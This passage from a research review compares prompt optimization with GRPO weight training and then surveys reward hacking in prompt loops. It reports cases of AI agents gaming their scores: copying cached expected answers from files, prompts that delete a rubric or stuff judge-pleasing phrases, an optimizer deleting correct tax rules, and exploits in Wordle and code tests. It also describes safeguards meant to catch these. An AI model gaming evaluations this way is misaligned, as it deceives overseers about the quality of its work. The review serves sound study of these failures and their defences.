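A user can't skip the rollouts after the 678th, because they have to finish the search to learn that it finds nothing better. The comparison also treats the methods differently, because it counts GRPO's whole run even though its validation checks, made every 20 steps, may have found its best weights long before the end.

Another difference in how rollouts are counted favours GRPO. Its 24,000 rollouts cover only training, while most of the rollouts in GEPA's totals are for validation. If GRPO's validation checks used all 300 HotpotQA validation tasks, they would add about 7,500 rollouts. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts, the ones that supply feedback, to find its best prompts.

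GRPO might also work with fewer attempts per task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which groups of two attempts did as well as groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. With two attempts instead of 12, the same 500 steps would take 4,000 rollouts, close to GEPA's average. Agrawal and colleagues didn't try this, and it may work poorly on hard tasks. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, two attempts will have different scores only 18% of the time.

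### LoRA, optimizer costs and model size

Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This takes fewer computing resources but might limit what GRPO can learn. To check, they also trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA led by about the same margin. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the result on HoVer, but they didn't run this check on the other five tasks, including AIME, where GRPO was ahead.

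The length of training may matter more. According to the same paper, recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts for GRPO, so a run of 24,000 is fairly short. Under the listed settings, GRPO also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the run, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times.

A rollout count leaves out calls to the optimizer model. The omission is small here because Qwen3 8B wrote its own prompts, using only 17 to 90 calls per task. The six GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. GRPO needed a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for training and more GPUs to produce the rollouts. GEPA would cost more with a larger optimizer model, especially if the traces were long.

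The comparison with GRPO used only one small target model. Most prompt-optimization experiments have used small or early models, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Larger models may follow a detailed prompt more reliably, but they may also need less of the advice it contains.

### Evidence in favour of weight training

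Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, tested a much simpler loop than GEPA. An optimizer model reads feedback from rollouts and revises a single lineage of prompts, with no candidate pool or Pareto front. This loop matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger optimizer models. In interactive games, it was broadly competitive with GEPA, but GRPO beat prompt optimization on some tasks. The results are evidence against the need for GEPA's more elaborate search and against the idea that prompt optimization generally beats weight training.

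Ye and Benton (2026) found a larger gap in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which studied tasks with no simple test of success. Qwen3 8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model scored the work out of 100 in place of a human expert.

Training directly on the expert's scores with GRPO raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. GEPA-style prompt optimization did not improve the story scores and raised the plan scores by about 4.5 points, a quarter of GRPO's gain. Ye and Benton conclude that the best performance requires changing the weights. However, direct training used on the order of 100,000 expert evaluations, while prompt optimization used hundreds to thousands. The experiment shows that weight training can reach higher scores, but not that it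 would do so with the same number of evaluations.

Even Agrawal is more cautious about prompts in his later work. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), on which he is one of three lead authors, states that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains available from changing the weights. Its reinforcement-learning runs lasted up to 1,500 steps.

The mathematics results show the same pattern. GRPO scored highest on AIME in the original comparison, and GEPA also failed to improve AIME scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a different small model.

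### What prompts and weights can change

Tiwari and colleagues write the objective for a system with weights $\theta$ and prompt $\phi$ as

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\phi)$$

where $r$ is the score for answer $y$ on task $x$. GEPA searches over $\phi$ with $\theta$ fixed, and GRPO searches over $\theta$ with $\phi$ fixed. The best combination of the two must be at least as good as the best result from changing either alone. But a real search may never find it, so a win for GRPO doesn't prove that no prompt could have done as well.

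A prompt can have large effects on a model's behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt combined the usual instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the words "final answer" instead of a number. The model may still have been able to solve the problems, so the result is better evidence of a prompt's effect on format than of its effect on mathematical skill.

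The six-task comparison also used small training sets, which suit prompt optimization. Both methods had the same 45 to 150 examples per task. GRPO trained on each HotpotQA example about 13 times and each AIME example about 44 times, which increases the risk of overfitting. The comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank with thousands of different examples. More data may help weight training, while Gao and colleagues found that adding varied questions can make good prompts harder to identify.

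### Costs after training, transfer and control

The target model must process a long prompt on every call. If the shop's optimized prompt is 1,000 tokens longer than its seed prompt, a million complaints add a billion input tokens. At $0.40 per million tokens, that costs $400, more than four times what Agrawal and colleagues spent on their six GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari criticize existing optimizers for producing verbose, repetitive prompts. Weight training adds no text to the input, but the shop may have to pay for its own copy of the model. None of these studies compares the total cost over a system's lifetime.

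Prompts are easier to move to another model than trained weights are. Prompts that GEPA optimized on Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, and Chang and Chen found that their prompts worked without changes on other target models, especially within the same family. The benefit can shrink or disappear, so a team should retest its prompts after switching models. Trained weights are specific to one model, so a team that switches usually has to repeat the training.

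The shop can undo either kind of change by deleting the prompt, removing LoRA's added weights or reloading a saved copy of the original model. It can also correct part of a prompt, for example by deleting one bad rule about refunds and testing the rest. Removing a single learned behavior from trained weights is harder.

People can read a prompt before they use it and may spot a copied answer or an unwanted rule. But they can't always tell from the wording how a prompt will affect the model. Few people would expect the trivia in the AIME prompt to do so much damage. None of these comparisons tested whether people who read an optimized prompt can predict the system's behaviour better than people who only test retrained weights.

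### Forgetting, and training both at once

Training a model's weights can damage abilities it already has, which is called forgetting. It can also reduce plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Prompt optimization avoids permanent damage because the weights stay fixed. But a prompt written for one set of tasks can still hurt performance on another while it is in use, as in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with GEPA's long terminal-agent prompt.

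Training a model's weights doesn't always harm its other skills. *Playpen* (2025) trained models on dialogue games and compared GRPO with two methods that learn from fixed sets of examples. Only GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar games without harming other skills.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by training the prompt and the weights together. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, repeats four steps:

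1. Choose the tasks for the next six weight updates.
2. Run GEPA on these tasks, with the current model as the target and a separate, fixed model as the optimizer. Keep four or eight prompts from the Pareto front.
3. Divide the attempts at each task equally among these prompts, and calculate advantages across the whole group.
4. Update the weights six times, then start again.

Mixing prompts can help when a task is hard. Suppose the model makes two attempts with each of four prompts, and succeeds both times with one prompt but fails with the other three. The group of eight then has two successes, and the advantages are again +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. If all eight attempts had used one of the poor prompts, they might all have failed, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

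Most experiments used Qwen3 8B. The table compares Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone on three tasks: predicting a program's output (CodeIO), mathematics, and a hard version of HoVer. The ceilings are the levels that accuracy would approach with more training, estimated by fitting a curve to the validation scores.

| Task | Ceiling with weights alone (%) | Ceiling with both (%) | Reduction in steps |
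|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0 | 47.4 | 3.0 times |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 | 1.4 times |
| Hard HoVer | 17.3 | 25.0 | 3.0 times |

The last column shows how many times fewer weight-update steps the combined method needed to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone. Each cycle also uses rollouts for GEPA, so total rollouts fall by a smaller factor than steps do. The ceilings are extrapolated, so they are less certain than the measured scores.

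At the same accuracy, the combined method, Fast-Slow Training, changed the original model's output probabilities up to 70% less than training the weights alone. The researchers then trained models on mathematics with each method and used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them hard HoVer. The model trained only through its weights fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the Fast-Slow Training model learned about as well as one that had skipped the mathematics training. When the first task was physics, the difference was smaller, with the weights-only model finishing at 19.9% and the Fast-Slow Training model at 24.2%.

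Another test changed the task every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO to physics. During the CodeIO stage, reinforcement learning alone reached 21.1% at best, while the combined method reached 39.8%. This supports the idea that keeping task-specific lessons in the prompt leaves the weights better able to learn later tasks.

In 2024, before GEPA, Soylu, Potts and Khattab argued that prompt optimization and fine-tuning work better together than alone. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues extended GRPO to compound systems in 2025 and combined it with prompt optimization. Agrawal and colleagues used that version of GRPO in their comparison, but without prompt optimization.

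*Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) extends the combination to an agent's tools. One loop trains the weights, and another uses GEPA's approach to edit prompts, tool descriptions, worked examples and reusable skills. The weight-training loop needs only one attempt per task instead of a group. This saves compute when each attempt is a long session in its own software environment, but the loop has to train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should score.

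### Training a model to write prompts

Reinforcement learning can also train the optimizer model and leave the target model unchanged. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3.5 9B to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The optimizer reads ten traces of the target model's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the target model's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions.

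The researchers trained a separate prompt writer for each of three benchmarks: a set of puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning questions (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and plans for stacking blocks (PlanBench). The table gives the target model's test accuracy, averaged over ten prompts that each come from a different set of ten traces.

| Benchmark | Gain before training | Gain after training | Accuracy after training (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol as writer (%) | Claude Opus 5 as writer (%) |
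|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | +5.5 | +16.8 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | +4.4 | +12.2 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| PlanBench | +17.1 | +41.4 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 58.1 |

The gains are in percentage points over a basic prompt. Training more than doubled the gains on every benchmark, and the trained small model beat both of the much larger models on two of the three. It also beat GEPA and TextGrad on those two, even though they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimizer model and chose their final prompts by validation. On the third, PlanBench, GEPA (50.8%) and TextGrad (51.5%) scored higher than the trained model.

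The experimental conditions favour the researchers' method. Their prompt-writing model was trained on the benchmark used for the comparison, while the larger models wrote prompts from only ten traces. The researchers also chose benchmarks where more reasoning helps the target model, and removed training questions where the choice of prompt made no difference.

Training required many rollouts of the target model. The writer produced 12,800 prompts, so testing each one once on ten questions would take about 128,000 rollouts. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with p1, where scoring one step's prompts took about 1,400 seconds even with only two answers per question. This much computation makes most sense if the trained writer can be reused.

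There is some evidence that prompt-writing skill learned in training carries over to new models and tasks. Prompts from the trained writers improved a target model six times larger and models from other families. On a logic benchmark that none of them had trained on, the writers did about as well as Claude Opus 5. They could also revise existing prompts, although they had trained only on writing new ones. On Enigmata, the trained writer's revisions of ten prompts gained 9.6 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions of the same prompts gained 2.8. But when the trained writer revised its own prompts, it gained no more than three points on any benchmark.

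Other attempts to train a prompt writer have had mixed results. Training did not help StablePrompt on classification tasks. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports a clearer benefit on the Letters List task, where prompts from its trained writer reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for GEPA. GFlowPO begins by testing 400 prompts without training on them, so GEPA can look competitive early in a run.

### Using written feedback to change weights

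Written feedback can also guide weight training. Ye and Benton used the expert's critiques to train a grader, a smaller model that predicts the expert's critique and score. They then used GRPO to train the target model on the grader's scores. Every few hundred steps, they had the expert critique new work from the target model and used these critiques to update the grader.

For the short stories, this method needed up to 20 times fewer expert evaluations than direct training to achieve about 80% of the gain, and three times fewer to achieve the full gain. For the experiment plans, it achieved the full gain with ten times fewer evaluations.

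They also tried putting the expert's guidance in the grader's prompt while leaving the grader's weights unchanged. This recovered up to 35% of the gain in both settings. That was a clear improvement for the stories, where an unadapted grader had recovered 8%, but not for the plans, where it had already recovered 39%. Changing the grader's weights worked much better than changing its prompt, though it generally took more expert evaluations.

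Graders trained only on the expert's scores stopped being reliable much sooner than graders trained on the full critiques, with their explanations. So written feedback was useful even when training changed the weights, which is further reason to doubt that GEPA's lead over GRPO came only from its use of prompts.

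## How prompts come to exploit the score

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its faults instead of doing the task better. Researchers have mostly studied it in reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights, but prompt optimization can produce it too, because any process that selects candidates by score will also keep those that the metric overrates.

### Why selection is enough

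Suppose the shop uses a judge that scores draft replies from 0 to 1 and overrates apologies. Staff would score the replies more reliably, but the loop never uses their scores.

| Reply prompt | Judge's score | Staff's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the customer's question. | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check the order record, then answer the question. | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Apologize three times, then answer the question. | 0.80 | 0.55 |

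The loop keeps the third prompt, which is the worst of the three. This can happen even if the optimizer model has no information about the judge's fault, since it may have proposed the apologies simply because they are polite. More validation tasks would correct a score that was high by chance, but they won't help here because the judge overrates apologies on every complaint.

The judge's scoring errors are dangerous when they favour some prompts over others. If the judge scored every reply 0.1 too high, the ranking would stay the same and the loop would choose the same prompt.

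*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of the problem. A score compresses many human requirements into one number, so a sound answer and a fabricated one can score the same. Optimization then favours the fabricated answer if it is easier to produce. Fixing the evaluator may not solve the problem, because the model and the evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

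An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often agents that repeatedly revise code improve their score without improving at all on the real task. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to optimize GPU code and 46.8% of attempts to optimize algorithms.

### The first experiments, in 2024

Two studies from 2024 found reward hacking in loops that did not change the model's weights. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, had a model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement. In tests with simulated readers, the tweets also became more toxic. The toxicity was a harmful side effect of pursuing engagement and doesn't show that the engagement score was wrong.

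In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 acted as both the author and the judge of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored each essay out of 10 and commented on it, and the author revised it. Three people then scored every version using the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge's and human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

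A separate copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore depended on the judge seeing the earlier drafts and comments. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

One loop produces tweets and the other an essay, but neither stores a revised prompt, so the next task starts from the original instructions. A prompt loop usually has its judge read each output alone, which may prevent the kind of inflation that Pan and colleagues found. But an exploit that enters the stored prompt affects every later episode.

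Later work suggests that newer models have the same weakness. *COBALT* (2026) found that recent models still exploit faulty tests when they revise code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle with a memory that carried over between games and a way to obtain the hidden solution. Three models often needed several games to find the exploit, but almost always used it again after the first time. Two other models never used it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents reused remembered shortcuts that had been associated with high scores.

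### Four cases from production

The most detailed reports of prompts exploiting the score come from Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. Wahi ran prompt-optimization loops for several months on contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment, and recorded eleven ways the evaluation failed.

A language model rated software repositories from 1 to 5, and an optimization loop rewrote its prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One candidate prompt replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without the expected ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept this prompt until a person found it in an audit.

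A program that gives every repository the same score can have a lower average error than a lenient judge. If four repositories have reference scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.25. A program that always gives 3 has an average error of 0.5, even though its score doesn't depend on the quality of the code.

In compliance review, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

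Wahi attributes the whole gain to the wording. But the same kind of judge had also failed correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low. Some of the gain could come from correct explanations that the judge now accepted.

**Cached answers.** An agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases because it could open files left over from earlier evaluations and copy the expected answers. Without file access, it scored 68.1%. Scores on five other suites (sets of test cases) also rose to 100%, from as low as 35.3% without file access. The agent found the exploit while doing the task, without a rewritten prompt, but a prompt-optimization loop could make such behaviour permanent by adding an instruction to search the files first.

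A program that imported human decisions marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the clause's record. It wrongly labelled one agreement compliant when the agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it. The optimizer model then removed the tax rules from the prompt.

This last case seems to conflict with the TextGrad experiment in which false answers did no detectable harm. The difference may be that those answers were random, so they supported no particular false rule. The errors from the faulty import were always in the same direction, and the optimizer model could correct the apparent mistake by deleting a specific instruction.

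These are uncontrolled reports from one author. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most results come from single runs, all the models belonged to one family, and the systems are not public. The reports show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

Singhal and colleagues tested how often optimizers write prompts that game the evaluation criteria, and report rates of 86% for TextGrad and 37% for their own method, PrefPO. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* runs GEPA on tasks with exploitable scores. It predicts that any exploit GEPA learns will appear in the prompt in plain English, because the prompt is the only place to store it. A reader could then delete that instruction and test the rest of the prompt. But a reader who doesn't know how the judge scores may miss an exploit like the copied wording, because an instruction to use standard terms may look like good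 practice.

### Weights, selection and prompts

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares how weight training, prompt optimization and output selection can exploit a score. Output selection runs an unchanged model several times and returns the highest-scoring attempt. The paper draws on the production cases above, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

Weight training can change a model's behaviour in the most ways, but the paper uses a small calculation to show that whether it is the most dangerous method depends on which outputs the metric overrates. An imaginary model has five possible outputs, with an average true quality of 0.31. One metric overrates two poor outputs that the model produces only 4% of the time. Another overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time. The table gives the average true quality under the strongest optimization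 in each case.

| Method | Fault in rare outputs | Fault in a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with any change in probabilities allowed | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection of the best of 4,096 attempts | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt, represented by a single limited dial | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The dial shifts the probabilities of all five outputs together, so it can't concentrate on the worst of the rare ones. This protects the prompt from the first fault but not from the second. Real prompts are far more flexible than a single dial, so the numbers don't predict how any real method will behave, but they show that no method is always the safest.

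Moderate optimization helped when the fault was in the rare outputs. True quality rose to about 0.67 with weights and 0.68 with selection, then fell while the measured score kept rising. A loop that tracks only the measured score therefore can't detect when true quality starts to fall.

In weight training, the model must produce an exploit by chance before the score can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which exploit a model would find first by multiplying how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a model produces a meaningless answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers will reward it about three times.

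In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploited pattern had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of these runs. The researchers had to add such patterns to the model's training data because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained any.

An optimizer model that reads the judge's comments can write an instruction that makes a rare behaviour common at once, so a prompt loop may not need to wait for it. Feedback text helps GEPA learn from few rollouts, but it could also show the optimizer what a faulty judge rewards. None of these studies tests that possibility directly.

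### A limit on how far the score can mislead

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also gives a bound on how much worse a metric's overestimate can become. Let $g$ be the average measured score minus the average true quality. If $\pi_0$ is the system with its old prompt and $\pi$ the system with its new one, then

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

Here $M$ is the difference between the metric's largest and smallest possible errors, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over tasks, which measures how much the probabilities of the system's outputs have changed.

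The bound holds because the average error can change by at most $M$ times the share of probability that moves between outputs, and that share is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality.

Suppose the shop's old prompt produces an apology in 50% of replies and the new one in 60%, and the replies are otherwise the same. Then

$$d = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02$$

With $M = 1$, the overestimate can grow by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$. If the judge's average score rises by 0.15, true quality must have risen by at least 0.05. The overestimate can grow by almost as much as the bound allows. If the judge overrates every apology by 1 and scores all other replies correctly, the increase of 10 percentage points in the share of apologies raises the overestimate by 0.1.

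The bound adds nothing for large changes, where $d$ is 2 or more, because the average error can never change by more than $M$ anyway. If the score and true quality both run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2, because the metric could overrate some outputs by 1 and underrate others by 1.

Some prompt loops limit the number of edits in each round, but this doesn't limit $d$. One edit that adds "Always answer 'delivery'" would change most of the complaint sorter's outputs, while adding a page of advice might change almost none. Many small edits can also add up to a large change. To find $d$, the shop would need the probabilities of whole outputs under both prompts, which many hosted models don't provide.

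Output selection has an advantage here because the number of attempts $n$ limits $d$ to $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the better of two attempts keeps $d$ to at most 0.19, so with $M = 1$ the overestimate can grow by no more than 0.31.

### Reinforcement learning as a search for loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with three methods that don't change the weights. They built 72 simulated rule systems, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and scored a model's plans by their outcomes. The instructions did not ask for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it and continued.

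The "historical" set uses real regulations with later amendments removed. The synthetic set contains planted loopholes, and the fictional set moves the same loopholes to invented worlds. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of rollouts.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts in one pass | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
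| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights finds loopholes that the other methods miss. In this table, reinforcement learning leads only on the historical set, and it trails a single pass of repeated attempts by more than eight points on the fictional set. However, when they trained on the historical set and tested on the other two, the best version beat direct training there by over 15 points, which would put reinforcement learning ahead on all three.

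The paper also reports that reinforcement learning scored 25 times higher than repeated prompting, but that figure comes from one example about social-media engagement. None of the three alternatives was a loop like GEPA that reads detailed feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how such a loop would compare.

### Safeguards and what they miss

Wahi built a system called PROCTOR to contain the failures in the production cases. It divides the work among four roles. An orchestrator runs the tests and applies changes. A critic diagnoses failures, an optimizer drafts a small change to the prompt, and a reviewer called the Teacher grades the draft. Only the orchestrator has tools. A change must pass three steps:

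1. The orchestrator runs mechanical checks. It rejects a draft with too many edits or examples, an instruction to read files or run commands, or a change that breaks the required output format.
2. The Teacher checks whether the change is clear and general. It can reject a draft that passed the mechanical checks but can't rescue one that failed them.
3. The orchestrator applies the change and reruns the training cases. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

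Over about fifty rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals, but that total overstates the evidence for its design. Six were changes that lowered the pass rate, which any loop with an acceptance test would reject. Two were drafts with too many examples, which the optimizer's own instructions had allowed. One was the deleted rubric, which had passed the automatic test in an early prototype. The clearest successes were catching three drafts that told the agent to read files or run commands.

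The next table gives estimates of which safeguards would have caught each production case. The estimates are based on how the safeguards work, because nobody has tested them separately on these failures.

| Safeguard | Deleted rubric | Copied wording | Cached answers | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set with the same metric | No | No | No | Only if its labels are correct |
| Several judges | No | Possibly | No | No |
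| Mechanical checks and limits | Yes | No | Yes, by blocking file access | No |
| Separate roles | Probably | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Impossible test case | No | No | Yes | No |

An untouched test set catches memorized answers well. *P^2O* (2026) argues that GEPA removes prompts that merely store training answers, because it selects prompts on separate tasks, where stored answers gain nothing. But fixed phrases that raise a judge's scores will raise them on new contracts too. To catch this, the shop would need both new complaints and a different way to score them, such as having staff read a sample. The test set must also be large enough. PROCTOR's largest had 19 cases, so the 10.5-point gain that Wahi cites as evidence of real improvement amounts to two cases.

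Using several judges makes it harder for a prompt to score well by exploiting one judge's preferences. This helps less if all the judges favor long answers or familiar phrases, and optimizing against the same panel for long enough may produce prompts that exploit the judges' shared faults.

Improving a single judge can also be hard. Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the code judge's rubric, and exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above its starting level of 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories out of 54. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

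Persuasive wording doesn't affect the result of a mechanical check, and running one takes almost no compute. In one round on 100 cases, the critic, optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the prompt used about 45 million. But a check catches only the problems its author thought of. For example, a draft prompt could tell the agent to look at files, using wording that the check doesn't recognize.

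Separating the roles prevents the model that writes a change from approving it. But the reviewer is still a language model, and reading a change doesn't show what it will do. The Teacher approved all six changes that later lowered the pass rate, including one that took it from 88.9% to 33.3%. PROCTOR also gives the optimizer up to three attempts to answer the Teacher's objections, so the optimizer may learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the prompt.

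An impossible test case has an expected answer that no honest system would give. The idea came from a case in the contract suite that mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that copied cached answers passed it, which exposed them. The shop could add the complaint "Charged twice for one order" with the label "product fault". A system that answers "product fault" has probably seen the labels, though a bug or a chance error could produce the same answer. An agent that copies only some of the answers could escape detection.

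The shop would have to keep this case out of the ordinary score and away from the optimizer model. Otherwise the model could treat it as a real failure and change a correct billing rule, just as the wrong label led to the removal of the tax rules. No safeguard in the table reliably catches an accidental wrong label. In the tax case, the human reviewer's comments could have exposed the mistake, because the import program sometimes marked a clause as acceptable when the comment beside it described a violation.

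## Who controls the objective

A metric can favour a prompt that customers would never choose even when it works exactly as its owner intended, and not only when it has an unintended fault, such as a judge overrating apologies.

Suppose the shop's assistant answers support tickets, and the support manager scores prompts by the share of tickets closed. A ticket closes if the customer doesn't write back within three days. The loop compares two instructions, and the shop later phones a sample of customers to ask whether the assistant solved their problems.

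| Instruction | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the next step and ask the customer to write back if it fails. | 70% | 66% |
| Assure the customer that the matter is settled. | 85% | 48% |

The loop keeps the second instruction because it has no access to the phone results. It has worked if the manager wanted fewer open tickets, but if the manager wanted satisfied customers, the same prompt with the same score has exploited a poor measure.

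The metric is one of seven places where someone can change what the loop pursues.

| Part of the loop | Who usually decides | A change that favours closing tickets | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data and labels | Application builder | Leave out disputed tickets | Compare the sample with all tickets |
| Metric or judge | Application builder, often with another model as judge | Count silence as success | Measure solved problems separately |
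| Feedback text | Staff, customers, tools or a judge | Criticize replies that lead to another message | Read the feedback |
| Meta-prompt | Author of the optimizer software | Ask for prompts that end conversations | Read the software's settings |
| Optimizer model's idea of "better" | Model developer, through training | Prefer reassurance to explanation | Compare several optimizer models |
| Acceptance rule | Software author and application builder | Ignore complaints if closures rise | Check the weights and the rejected prompts |
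| Decision to deploy | Application builder | Install every winner automatically | Check who approved the prompt |

Customers have the least control. They can supply ratings and comments, but the builder decides whether those count.

### Task data and labels

A builder can change which prompt wins without changing the metric, by choosing which tickets to test on. Suppose 80% of a shop's tickets are simple and 20% are disputes about refunds. One prompt closes 80% of the simple tickets and 60% of the disputes, while another closes 84% and 30%. Across all tickets, the first prompt leads by 76% to 73.2%. If the builder leaves out the disputes, the second leads by 84% to 80%. Both sets of scores are accurate, so an auditor would have to compare the sample with the shop's full records to find the omission.

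Another model can supply the reference answers. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* describes an option for customers who have no reference answers but were satisfied with an earlier Google model. The earlier model answers the sample prompts, and its answers become the "ground truth". The loop then rewards a new prompt for reproducing those answers, including any mistakes. If the shop's old assistant told customers that their refunds had been paid when they hadn't, the new one would score well by repeating the error. Google recommends this option only for moving to a new model.

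### The inverted-reward experiment

Agrawal and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that whoever chooses the metric decides what the loop optimizes for. When they inverted GEPA's score, the search produced the trivia-filled prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%.

GEPA searched with AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, so the damage carried over to new problems in the 2025 test.

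The ordinary prompt and GEPA's prompt both used the words "final answer" as a placeholder, and the model usually copied those words out when the trivia was present. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of the trivia and the strict format, because the format alone had not caused this problem.

In this experiment, the researchers changed more than the sign of the score, since they also instructed the optimizer model to add material such as trivia. The result still shows that GEPA's search does not inherently favor useful prompts.

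Anyone who measured accuracy would notice this loss immediately. The ticket metric creates the opposite problem, because the manager sees the score rise.

### Objectives stated in words

A builder can also state the objective in words and have a model apply it. PrefPO, the method that Singhal and colleagues presented in 2026, needs only a starting prompt and a written criterion, such as "Solve the customer's problem politely." Each round has three steps:

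1. PrefPO picks two prompts from a pool and runs the target model with each.
2. A judge compares the outputs, decides which better meet the criterion, and explains why.
3. The optimizer model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

The judge assesses what the prompts produce without seeing the prompts themselves, but its judgments still determine what the criterion means in practice. If it reads only the assistant's reply, it can't check whether a refund arrived, and it may favor a reply that confidently says the matter is settled.

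On nine Big-Bench Hard tasks, GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a basic prompt. PrefPO raised this to 83.9% without labels on its training examples and 87.5% with them. The difference was largest on questions about ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy was 67.7% without labels and 81.8% with them. More unlabelled examples didn't help on this task, probably because the judge couldn't identify the right answers. A written criterion is therefore a weak substitute for labels when the task is difficult for the judge.

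Precise wording doesn't prevent shortcuts either. When one task required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad changed the requirement to exactly 65. Other optimized prompts set a limit of 200 words when the user had allowed 300, or banned words that the user had not mentioned. These changes make the check easier to pass but restrict the answer in ways the user didn't request.

The judge used to detect such shortcuts also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts. Its much higher rates for TextGrad and PrefPO are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often shortcuts occur.

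### Feedback text and the meta-prompt

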